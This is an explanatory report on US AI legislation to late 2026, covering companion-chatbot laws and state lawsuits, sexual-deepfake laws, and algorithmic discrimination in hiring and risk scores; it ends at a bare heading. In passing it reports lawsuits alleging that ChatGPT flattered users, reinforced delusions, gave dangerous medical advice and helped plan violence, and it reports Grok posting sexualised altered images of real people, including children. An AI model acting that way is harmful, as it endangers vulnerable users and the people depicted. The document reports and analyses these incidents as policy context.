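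California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 243 in October 2025. It requires a reminder every three hours for minors, referrals to crisis services, and measures to keep sexually explicit images from minors. According to Governing, a magazine on state and local government, legislators narrowed the bill considerably before passing it and lost at least one supporter as a result. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced the bill as part of a package for children's online safety and said the package would let innovation continue.

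The hearings cannot explain these first laws, because New York's came before them and California's was already well advanced by September. The hearings may have had more influence on the 2026 bills.

### The bills of 2026, and why the counts differ

Chatbots were the largest category of state AI legislation in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *Explosion of companion chatbot bills signals legislator alarm*. The Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states by March 2026, up from eight or nine bills in 2025. Its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) later listed nearly 126 in 37 states.

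By 1 July, Brennen had counted 14 laws among the more than 100 companion-chatbot bills of 2026. Two months later, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported only 12.

| Counted by | Date | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Privacy Forum | March 2026 | 98 bills | All chatbot bills, about half of them on companions |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Later in 2026 | Nearly 126 bills | All chatbot bills |
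| Brennen | 1 July 2026 | More than 100 bills, 14 laws | Bills on companion chatbots; laws of 2026 on companions "or similar" |
| Tobey and colleagues | September 2026 | 12 laws | Companion laws of 2025 and 2026 |

Timing explains only part of the gap between the bill counts. If half of the 98 bills in March concerned companions, that makes about 49. Even if all 28 bills added later did too, the total would be 77, well short of Brennen's figure. Brennen must be counting some bills as companion bills that the Future of Privacy Forum puts in another category. Counting the rows of the online tracker gives an even smaller number, because the table lists only bills that have passed at least one chamber (Gluck and Fryc, 2026).

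The 12 laws include New York's and California's from 2025, so only ten date from 2026, four fewer than Brennen's 14. Brennen's 14 come from six states where Democrats control the governorship and both legislative chambers and eight where Republicans do. Of the other ten, six come from Democratic states (Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington) and four from Republican ones (Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska). Both counts have six laws from Democratic states, so the four missing laws are probably from Republican states and fall under "similar". One may be Tennessee's law on chatbots that offer mental health care, a type that Tobey and colleagues list separately.

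Other counts need similar care. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (June 2026) reports that twelve states enacted laws "in 2026", but it lists only eleven, including New York and California. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists the same eleven states for June, and Hawaii then became the twelfth. For 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum counts five chatbot laws and Brennen counts two, because the Forum includes laws in Maine, New Hampshire and Utah that were not about companions.

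Fourteen of the more than 100 chatbot bills in 2026 became law, a success rate below 14%. That is not far above the 2025 rate for AI bills in general, which MLex, a regulatory news service, puts at under 10%. Chatbots stand out more for the number of legislators who filed bills than for the share of bills that passed.

### What the laws require

All 12 laws require providers to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI system, and to have a protocol for recognising suicidal statements and referring the user to a crisis service. Their other requirements vary a good deal.

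Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for every user, while California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require one only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. OpenAI reports that teenagers spend on average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, so a three-hour reminder would reach only the heaviest users, who may well be the ones at most risk.

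Ten of the 12 laws, all but New York's and Rhode Island's, add duties towards minors. Providers must take reasonable measures to block sexually explicit content, avoid rewarding a child for staying in the conversation, and prevent emotional manipulation, such as discouraging the child from asking an adult for help. They must generally also give parents tools to manage privacy settings and screen time.

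These duties usually apply when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia also require providers to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate the user's age, though Georgia does so only where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies it.

Connecticut forbids a company to offer a companion chatbot to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The other laws let a company defend itself by showing that it made a reasonable effort, but Connecticut's test depends on what the product might do. That test is hard for a language model to meet, because a persistent user can get it to produce almost any text.

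Crisis protocols also differ by state. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a stronger response to users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, and Oregon's law ties that response to clinical best practice. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the protocols to threats against other people, and Georgia and Washington extend them to eating disorders.

In March the Future of Privacy Forum observed that most of the safety measures in the bills were reactive. Many bills required a chatbot to offer a hotline once a user was in distress, but none would have made it end a risky conversation or limit the length of a session.

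### Three ways to define a chatbot

A law's definition decides which companies have to do any of this. The Future of Privacy Forum identifies three influential approaches to defining a companion chatbot:

- California's law of 2025 asks what the system is capable of, namely whether it can simulate a social relationship with the user.
- New York's law of 2025 asks how the system behaves, for example whether it retains information about the user between sessions or starts conversations about feelings.
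- The GUARD Act, a proposed federal law, asks what the company intended, namely whether it designed or marketed the system as a companion.

A teenager might use a general-purpose assistant for homework and later start telling it about being lonely. Under a capability test, the assistant is probably covered, because it can sustain that kind of conversation, unless one of the law's exemptions applies. Under a behaviour test, coverage depends on whether the assistant remembers last week's conversation and asks about it unprompted. Under an intent test, the assistant is probably not covered, because the company sells it for study and work.

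Adam Raine's case is more like this example than like Setzer's case. An intent test would suit Character.AI but might well miss ChatGPT, the product in Raine's case, which later gave a California law its name.

Five of the 12 laws, those of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, are broader and cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", whether or not it forms a relationship with the user. All of the 12 except Hawaii's have exceptions for business tools or for limited functions, such as a character in a video game. It can be unclear whether a customer-service chatbot that also answers general questions is still "used for customer service", because many bills do not specify whether its primary purpose decides this.

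### California and New York go further

Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety on 10 September 2026. One of them, Senate Bill 1119 ("Adam's Law"), is named after Adam Raine. Its default settings limit a child to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, but parents can change them, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). The law also requires parental controls, risk assessments and independent audits of child safety. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that a chatbot operator must alert parents when its system detects a threat of self-harm.

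Under the June version of the bill, as summarised in CalMatters' legislative database, operators had to complete a risk assessment before offering a new or substantially modified chatbot in the state, starting on 1 July 2027. The assessment had to document how the chatbot performed on each type of harm, which is much more demanding than providing a notice and a hotline number. Newsom also signed a four-year moratorium on toys with AI chatbots for children under 16 and two bills setting standards for AI auditors, according to DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site.

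Early in 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. Child-safety and civil society groups criticised both the measure and the attempt to bypass the legislature, and the sponsors paused it. A bill analysis by the California State Assembly describes Senate Bill 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill as attempts to build on that proposal.

In April a business coalition opposed SB 1119 unless the legislature amended it, but called the bill an important step in the right direction (California Chamber of Commerce, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI supported the final law.

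New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a second chatbot law on 28 October. It prohibits 12 categories of "unsafe" features for users under 18 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the prohibited features include suggesting to a minor that the chatbot is human, claiming a personal relationship with the child, presenting its output as personal opinions, and flattering the child. Violations can cost up to $25,000 each, and providers must offer more than one way to check age, including one that does not require a government ID, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

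State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. The state Assembly passed it unanimously in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

California's law mostly tells companies what process to follow, while New York's bans particular behaviour. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A tutoring chatbot that praises a pupil's essay might count as flattering a minor. Vague prohibitions can deter more harm than precise ones, but they leave much of the interpretation to the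 attorney general and the courts.

### State lawsuits and the federal bills

State attorneys general have sued chatbot developers without waiting for the new laws. In January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Florida was the first to sue OpenAI, in June. On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

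The eight states suing OpenAI argue that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. All of the states but Arizona have Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

The suits rest on consumer protection law, which already prohibits deceiving customers, so attorneys general can sue even in states without companion-chatbot laws. Five of the eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Kansas, Montana and West Virginia) are not among the 12 that have such laws. Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed a chatbot bill in June, and the state's attorney general sued four months later.

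Attorneys general also had a recent success to copy. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children on its social media platforms (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The OpenAI suits are still a much smaller effort than the litigation against Meta, which 42 attorneys general joined in 2023. OpenAI replied that it already has protections for children and wants rules that apply to the whole industry.

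Congress has moved more slowly. In October 2025, soon after their hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. It was still a proposal in March 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum counted three federal chatbot bills. The Forum also reported that month that House members were adding chatbot rules, the SAFE Bots Act, to the KIDS Act, a broader bill on children's online safety. In June, Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed another chatbot bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

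The House overwhelmingly approved a bipartisan package on children's online safety on 29 June (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). Several senators had called the package "toothless" by the time a Senate committee approved four bills on addictive design and AI chatbots on 5 August (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The committee approved one of the four, the Kids Online Safety Act, unanimously (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). Both chambers favour action but have not agreed on a text, and at the end of October the states were still legislating in the absence of a federal law.

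### Why chatbots moved so fast

The idea that visible victims drive attention fits this case well. Steve Padilla, the state senator behind both California laws, has said the issue hit close to home after Adam Raine's death. When Hochul signed New York's law, she read from a letter by a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died. The Future of Privacy Forum found that provisions in the 2026 bills closely mirror the lawsuits, with several states targeting engagement tricks and emotional manipulation.

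The victims' age also seems to matter. Some of the lawsuits concern adults, including a Colorado man whose mother blames ChatGPT for his suicide, but most of the stricter duties protect only minors.

Setzer's death in February 2024 did not lead to legislation by itself, and no state passed a companion-chatbot law that year. Before the first law passed, a lawsuit put a detailed account of the conversations on the public record. Courts were an accessible first venue because a parent can sue without persuading a legislative committee chair to act. The complaints then gave drafters a list of design features to prohibit. This sequence fits Baumgartner and Jones's account of people looking for a receptive institution better than a theory in which shocking events act on legislatures directly.

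Legislators could also draw on social media regulation. New York's second law extends the approach of an earlier state law on addictive social media feeds, and California's governor signed his chatbot law together with restrictions on social media. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, criticizes this borrowing in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). Ambrose argues that each new technology sets off a reflex to "protect the children", and that many chatbot bills simply copy age verification, content restrictions and bans that did not work for social media. Even if those measures worked better than Ambrose claims, the bills may still have taken them from social media regulation.

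The first chatbot laws, passed in 2025, borrowed the less contested parts of social media regulation. None of them set up a robust system of age verification, which is one of the more contested ideas.

Chatbot bills have support from both parties. Democrats introduced 53% of those the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking in March, and Republicans 46%. The parties mostly worked separately, but many laws still passed. The share of enacted AI laws with sponsors from both parties barely changed, from 32% in 2025 to 31% in 2026, according to Brennen, and Republican-backed chatbot bills were more likely to include strict age checks and parental oversight.

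President Trump's executive order of December 2025 exempted child safety from its campaign against state AI laws, which probably helped companion-chatbot laws slightly. The order came too late to explain the laws of 2025 or the hearings. But no Republican-controlled state passed a companion-chatbot law in Brennen's count for 2025, and eight passed one "or similar" in 2026. The order may have reassured Republican legislators, or they may have been copying California and New York, whose laws most of the new ones build on. The party totals are consistent with both explanations.

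### Google and the wording of the bills

Companies had a hand in some of this legislation. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, from an AI news publication, compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska in March 2026. All six closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but with changes that favoured industry:

- Five of the six, all but Georgia's, exempted chatbots housed within another service. This could have let companies such as Google and Meta avoid the rules.
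- They limited how victims could take companies to court, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general.
- They narrowed the circumstances in which a company had to treat a user as a child. Arizona's bill, for example, covered only "an account holder who is a minor".

Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative proposed changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about who wrote the exemptions. Similar wording in six bills suggests coordination, but legislators often copy from each other. The sponsor of Colorado's bill told The Colorado Sun that it borrowed from laws in other states. An executive at the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent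 on what they want to see".

Advocacy groups, as well as companies, proposed text for legislation. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* is a model law that treats chatbots as products whose makers are liable for harm, and more than 70 organisations have endorsed it. New York's law of October 2026 came partly from an advocacy group.

The evidence for industry influence is therefore fairly strong for the starting text and weaker for the final laws. Five of the six states passed a companion-chatbot law, and Arizona's governor vetoed the sixth bill. In Nebraska, the bill Google supported stalled in committee, and the state enacted its law through a different bill. Hawaii's law, which began as one of the bills Google backed, is the only one of the 12 without exceptions for business tools and other narrow uses. Colorado's final law requires companies to estimate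 users' ages, which is stricter than what Google's side had sought in Arizona or Hawaii. Legislators evidently changed the drafts in at least these respects.

No company had registered to lobby against Colorado's bill when The Colorado Sun reported on it, although one might expect organised opposition to keep such an issue off the agenda. Publicly fighting a child-safety bill is unattractive for a technology company, and a law that requires notices and hotline referrals is easy to comply with. The companies were interested in the definitions, the exemptions and who could sue, which a count of bills does not show.

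## Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are realistic images or videos, made or altered with AI, that show a real person naked or in a sexual act without that person's consent. Congress passed a law on them, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, in 2025, though it has yet to agree on a chatbot law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists 28 AI laws from 2023 to 2025 that affect companies. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the only federal law on the list, and the other 27 are state laws.

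### From celebrity videos to classmates

In 2019 the Amsterdam company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% of them as pornography made without consent. Politicians still quote the percentage. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat who has herself been a target, used it in a statement quoted in California Insider's *Senate passes bill allowing victims to sue over deepfake porn videos*. The percentage is a poor guide to 2026 because it dates from before anyone could make a convincing fake from a single photo.

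The problem reached schools in 2023. In Aledo, Texas, a student used existing software to turn innocent photos of other students into nude images and posted them anonymously on Snapchat, according to My Privacy Blog's *The Take It Down Act*. One in eight American teenagers has a friend who has been a target, the Riverfront Times reports. In January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X.

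Senators responded with two bills. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the DEFIANCE Act with one Democratic and two Republican colleagues after the Swift images, according to TechYes' *Defiance act senate passage deepfakes grok* (2026). The bill would let victims sue the people responsible. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024 after the Aledo case. The act made publishing the images a crime and required platforms to remove them.

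The Senate can pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Axios' *Catch me up* (2024) reported that Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected to DEFIANCE in June 2024. But the Senate passed it in July and TAKE IT DOWN in December. The House did not vote on either bill before that Congress ended, so both had to be reintroduced in 2025.

The Senate then passed TAKE IT DOWN unanimously in February 2025, the House approved it by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. Melania Trump, the first lady, had led the campaign for it.

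### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act does

The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" online. In the text of the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), this means an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone created with AI or other technology and that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. An obvious cartoon would not qualify. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that:

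- the person did not consent to its publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it.

If it shows a minor, they need to prove only an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse sexual desire. Similar rules apply to real intimate images. The maximum prison terms, which the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) summarises, are almost the same for both kinds:

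| Offence | Real image | Deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing an image of an adult | 2 years | 2 years |
| Publishing an image of a minor | 3 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish an image of an adult | 2 years | 18 months |
| Threatening to publish an image of a minor | 3 years | 30 months |

Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' content have also had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements and can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

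The Act does not punish someone who makes an image and keeps it, and a court might decide that sending an image to one person is not "publishing" it. The Congressional Research Service also points out that the removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal section treats "digital forgeries" separately. A platform could therefore argue it has no duty to remove deepfakes. That argument looks weak because the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction.

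The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed partly because little in it was new. States had spent about 12 years making it illegal to share real intimate images without consent, and in 2022 Congress gave victims a federal right to sue. Drafters mostly had to add fake images to an offence that legislators and courts already knew. Some of the companies the Act regulates also supported it. The Act is also very narrow, and MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026* describes Congress as turning to narrow AI bills because it cannot agree on a comprehensive one.

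### Free-speech objections and replies

Critics mainly object to the removal duty, which they consider too broad. Someone could ask a platform to remove a lawful image, and the user who posted it would have no way to contest the decision, whereas the takedown procedure in US copyright law lets the poster send a counter-notice. A platform also risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves an image up but is immune from claims if it wrongly removes one in good faith, so a cautious company would delete anything doubtful.

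Some critics also feared that powerful people would use the Act against their opponents. They could cite Trump's statement to Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself because nobody was treated worse online.

There are good reasons for fast removal, but Congress could have let the user who posted an image appeal afterwards without weakening the 48-hour limit. The duty covers only intimate images published without consent, so a complaint about a critical news article would be invalid. A request must identify the image, include a signature and contact details, and state a good-faith belief that the person did not consent. If a platform heard the appeal before removing the image, other users could copy it many times in the meantime.

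The criminal provisions are more likely to survive a constitutional challenge. The highest courts of Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas and Vermont have upheld similar state laws, most of them under strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test for restrictions on speech. Those cases mostly concerned real images, though, and a defendant in a deepfake case could point out that a fake image does not expose a private fact in the same way.

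### Enforcement in 2026

On 11 May 2026 the FTC reminded large platforms of their duties under the Take It Down Act (National Law Review). The recipients included Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X (ABA Journal, *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*, 2026). The FTC (2026) also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests. A day after the deadline, it warned 12 "nudify" sites, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites*, 2026).

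Prosecutors have also seized websites. In June, TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported that the department had seized sites that published forged nude images of famous women. In September, Manhattan district attorney Alvin Bragg announced the seizure of 12 more, which used the likenesses of about 1,200 people, according to Cole's *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026).

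James Strahler, the first person sentenced under the Take It Down Act, received 15 years in prison. Cole's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026) reports that his crimes involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against many victims. The Act allows at most three years for one offence, so his sentence must reflect other crimes or combine many counts. It is a poor guide to the likely sentence for posting one fake image.

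All these figures count what officials did. They do not show how many images platforms removed, or how many of those images were lawful.

### The Grok images and the stalled DEFIANCE Act

Around the start of 2026, users of X began replying to people's photos with requests such as "put her in a bikini". Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly posted the altered images. Recording Law's *DEFIANCE Act* (2026) reports about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. After weeks of criticism, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers.

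The TAKE IT DOWN Act was a poor fit for this scandal. Its requirement that platforms remove images did not take effect until May, and its definition of an intimate image probably does not cover a picture of an adult in a bikini. It is also unclear who "knowingly publishes" an image that a user requests and a chatbot posts.

Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) reports that the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act again on 13 January in response to the uproar. The bill would let victims sue anyone who knowingly made a sexual deepfake of them, shared it, requested and received it, or held it intending to share it. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) lists damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the image is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have ten years to sue, and labelling the image as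 fake would not be a defence.

Some free-speech advocates prefer this approach. *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, by the digital rights group Fight for the Future, describes the bill as specific enough to avoid censorship. The bill creates no takedown system, so platforms would have less reason to delete lawful posts.

Yet the House has not voted on it. Four people working on the bill said Republican leaders did not want to give Ocasio-Cortez, its lead House sponsor, a victory before a possible presidential campaign, according to a Politico report cited in Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026). Jim Jordan, the Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, called the bill very important but acknowledged that no committee action was planned. The bill's lead Republican sponsor, Laurel Lee, expressed "growing concern" about the delay.

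The four sources are anonymous and want the bill to pass, so their account of the leaders' motives calls for caution. The delay itself is clear, since the bill had nearly 60 House co-sponsors from both parties and was still stalled on 17 November, when Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol to campaign for it (CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026)). Hilton says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online. If the House does not vote before this Congress ends, the bill will lapse a second time.

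### Forty-eight states, and a ban on the tools

By October 2026, 48 US states had laws on sexual deepfakes, according to *Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software. The Riverfront Times reports that all 50 have "some sort of deepfake law", which could include laws on elections. Both numbers are far above the 14 states in the Future of Privacy Forum's list of AI laws, probably because the Forum does not track changes to criminal statutes.

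Most of these laws target the person who shares an image. Minnesota went further in 2026 by prohibiting website operators, software developers and others from letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not shown in the original photo. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). The European Union is reportedly also banning apps that create such images, with enforcement from December 2026 (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026).

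xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the Minnesota law took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. A district judge refused to block the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. xAI maintains that Grok has rigorous protections, and it has begun suing users who it says evade them.

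Opposition to the ban extends beyond companies that sell image generators. In a Techdirt post, Masnick (2026) condemned both nudify apps and Musk but called the law ridiculously overbroad. Minnesota's supreme court had earlier upheld the state's law against sharing intimate images without consent. The state's difficulties began when it went beyond people who publish images and targeted the company that makes the tool, which had money and a constitutional argument against the ban.

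### Why election deepfakes fared differently

Election deepfakes drew comparable publicity in January 2024, the same month as the Swift images. New Hampshire voters received robocalls in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law on robocalls covered AI voices. That April, a Senate subcommittee held one of its "Oversight of AI" hearings on election deepfakes.

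Amy Klobuchar and Josh Hawley, two of the senators behind DEFIANCE, also sponsored a bill against deceptive AI media about federal candidates. The Senate Rules Committee approved it in May 2024, but the full Senate did not pass it. States were more active, and by the end of 2025 the advocacy group Public Citizen counted 28 states with laws on political deepfakes.

Several of those laws were challenged in court. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody video that cloned Kamala Harris's voice, challenged two California laws, and a federal judge struck down both in August 2025. The judge ruled that one violated the First Amendment and that the other, which required large platforms to block or label certain content, conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Musk's X sued Minnesota over its election-deepfake law in April 2025, more than a year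 before xAI challenged the nudification ban.

Legal categories explain much of this difference. The TAKE IT DOWN Act exempts images that show a matter of public concern, and a fake video of a candidate almost always does. Legislators could not simply extend the offence of sharing intimate images to politics, where US courts protect speech most strongly. The robocall ruling fits this explanation, because an old law already applied and regulators acted within weeks.

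It also mattered that sexual deepfakes had few defenders. Satirists, campaigns and platforms all have reasons to oppose limits on political fakes, while almost nobody publicly defends posting fake nude images of a classmate. The two explanations are hard to separate because sexual deepfakes had both advantages and election deepfakes had neither. Sexual deepfakes also have more obvious individual victims. Minnesota's ban slightly favors the explanation based on opposition, because it concerned the same victims as the sharing laws but was challenged in court once it threatened a company's product.

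News coverage explains when the Senate acted better than it explains which bills became law. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act after the Swift images and again after the Grok images, but it stalled in the House both times. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law between the two scandals, with a Republican sponsor and the first lady's support.

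## Algorithmic discrimination

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when software that scores, ranks or screens people puts a group, such as women or older workers, at an unjustified disadvantage. Legislators took up the subject before most people had used a chatbot. In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law against it, but the state replaced that law in 2026 before it took effect.

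### How hiring software can discriminate

In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had built an experimental tool to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Engineers trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and the tool learned to mark down any CV that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It learned this preference from past hiring, in which men had done better, without being programmed to prefer men. Amazon abandoned the project and said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

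Discrimination is usually harder to spot than that. Suppose a program screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women and sends 300 men and 200 women on to a recruiter. Under a 1978 rule of thumb from US agencies, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. Here the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, so the employer would have to show that the program measures something the job requires. But a rejected woman knows only that she was rejected. The employer and the software company have the data that would show a pattern, but they may never have calculated the rates.

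### The reporting of the 2010s

Journalists and academics brought algorithmic discrimination to public attention. In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that courts in Florida used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

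Both could be right, as computer scientists and statisticians soon proved. For example, suppose 50 of 100 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A program catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who would not have reoffended. In the second it flags 20 people, eight of them wrongly, which is 10%. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program is perfect, it cannot satisfy both ideas of fairness. A legislature that requires software to be "free of bias" therefore has to choose a definition, and someone will object to any definition it chooses.

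In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% for lighter-skinned men. Within a few years, states were legislating on pretrial risk scores, hiring software, insurance and facial recognition.

### How the issue became partisan

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied this early period in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, using a survey and four case studies. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states responded. Of these, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern.

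The parties disagreed about what to do. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups worth listening to. The response rate was about 2%, and legislators who answer a survey on AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the agreement on urgency may be overstated. The party differences are more believable because they also appear in legislators' votes.

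A 2019 Idaho bill originally required proof that pretrial risk scores were free from bias. Opponents disputed that the scores were biased, and a representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". The Republican sponsor then stressed transparency instead, as did the American Bail Coalition, whose industry stood to lose if risk scores replaced cash bail. Legislators dropped the bias requirement, kept a rule that the public could inspect the tools, and passed the bill unanimously.

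A 2019 Illinois law required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. It left committee without debate and passed with support from both parties. Two years later an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. It included no penalties, but a small bloc of Republicans voted against it.

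In 2021 Colorado passed a law against unfair discrimination in insurers' use of outside data and predictive models. Fourteen industry witnesses opposed it or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. The vote followed party lines. The next year, a bill restricting the use of facial recognition by police and schools won some Republican votes, including from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses testified against it.

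Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI bills win support from both parties when they concern a new problem, such as software that nobody can inspect, and divide them when they concern an old one, such as racial inequality. They call the tactic of moving an issue into a friendlier policy area "subsystem shopping". The evidence also fits a simpler explanation based on whom a law burdens. The insurance law imposed duties on an industry with plenty of lobbyists, while the facial recognition law mostly restricted public bodies. The study also covers only bills that passed, so it cannot show whether discrimination bills failed more often.

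### Colorado's 2024 law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, went much further than these early laws. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in, decisions about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

Developers and deployers (the companies that use the systems) had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. An employer using screening software would have had to run a risk-management programme, assess the software's impact every year and after any major change, and report any discrimination it found to the attorney general within 90 days. The software company would have had to explain how it had tested for discrimination. Employers with fewer than 50 staff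 could avoid most of the paperwork if they met certain conditions.

The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" on a protected group. It therefore relied on existing law to decide what counted as discrimination, and its main innovation was to make companies look for it.

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act in May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect in February 2026, the National Law Review reported.

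### The delay and the replacement

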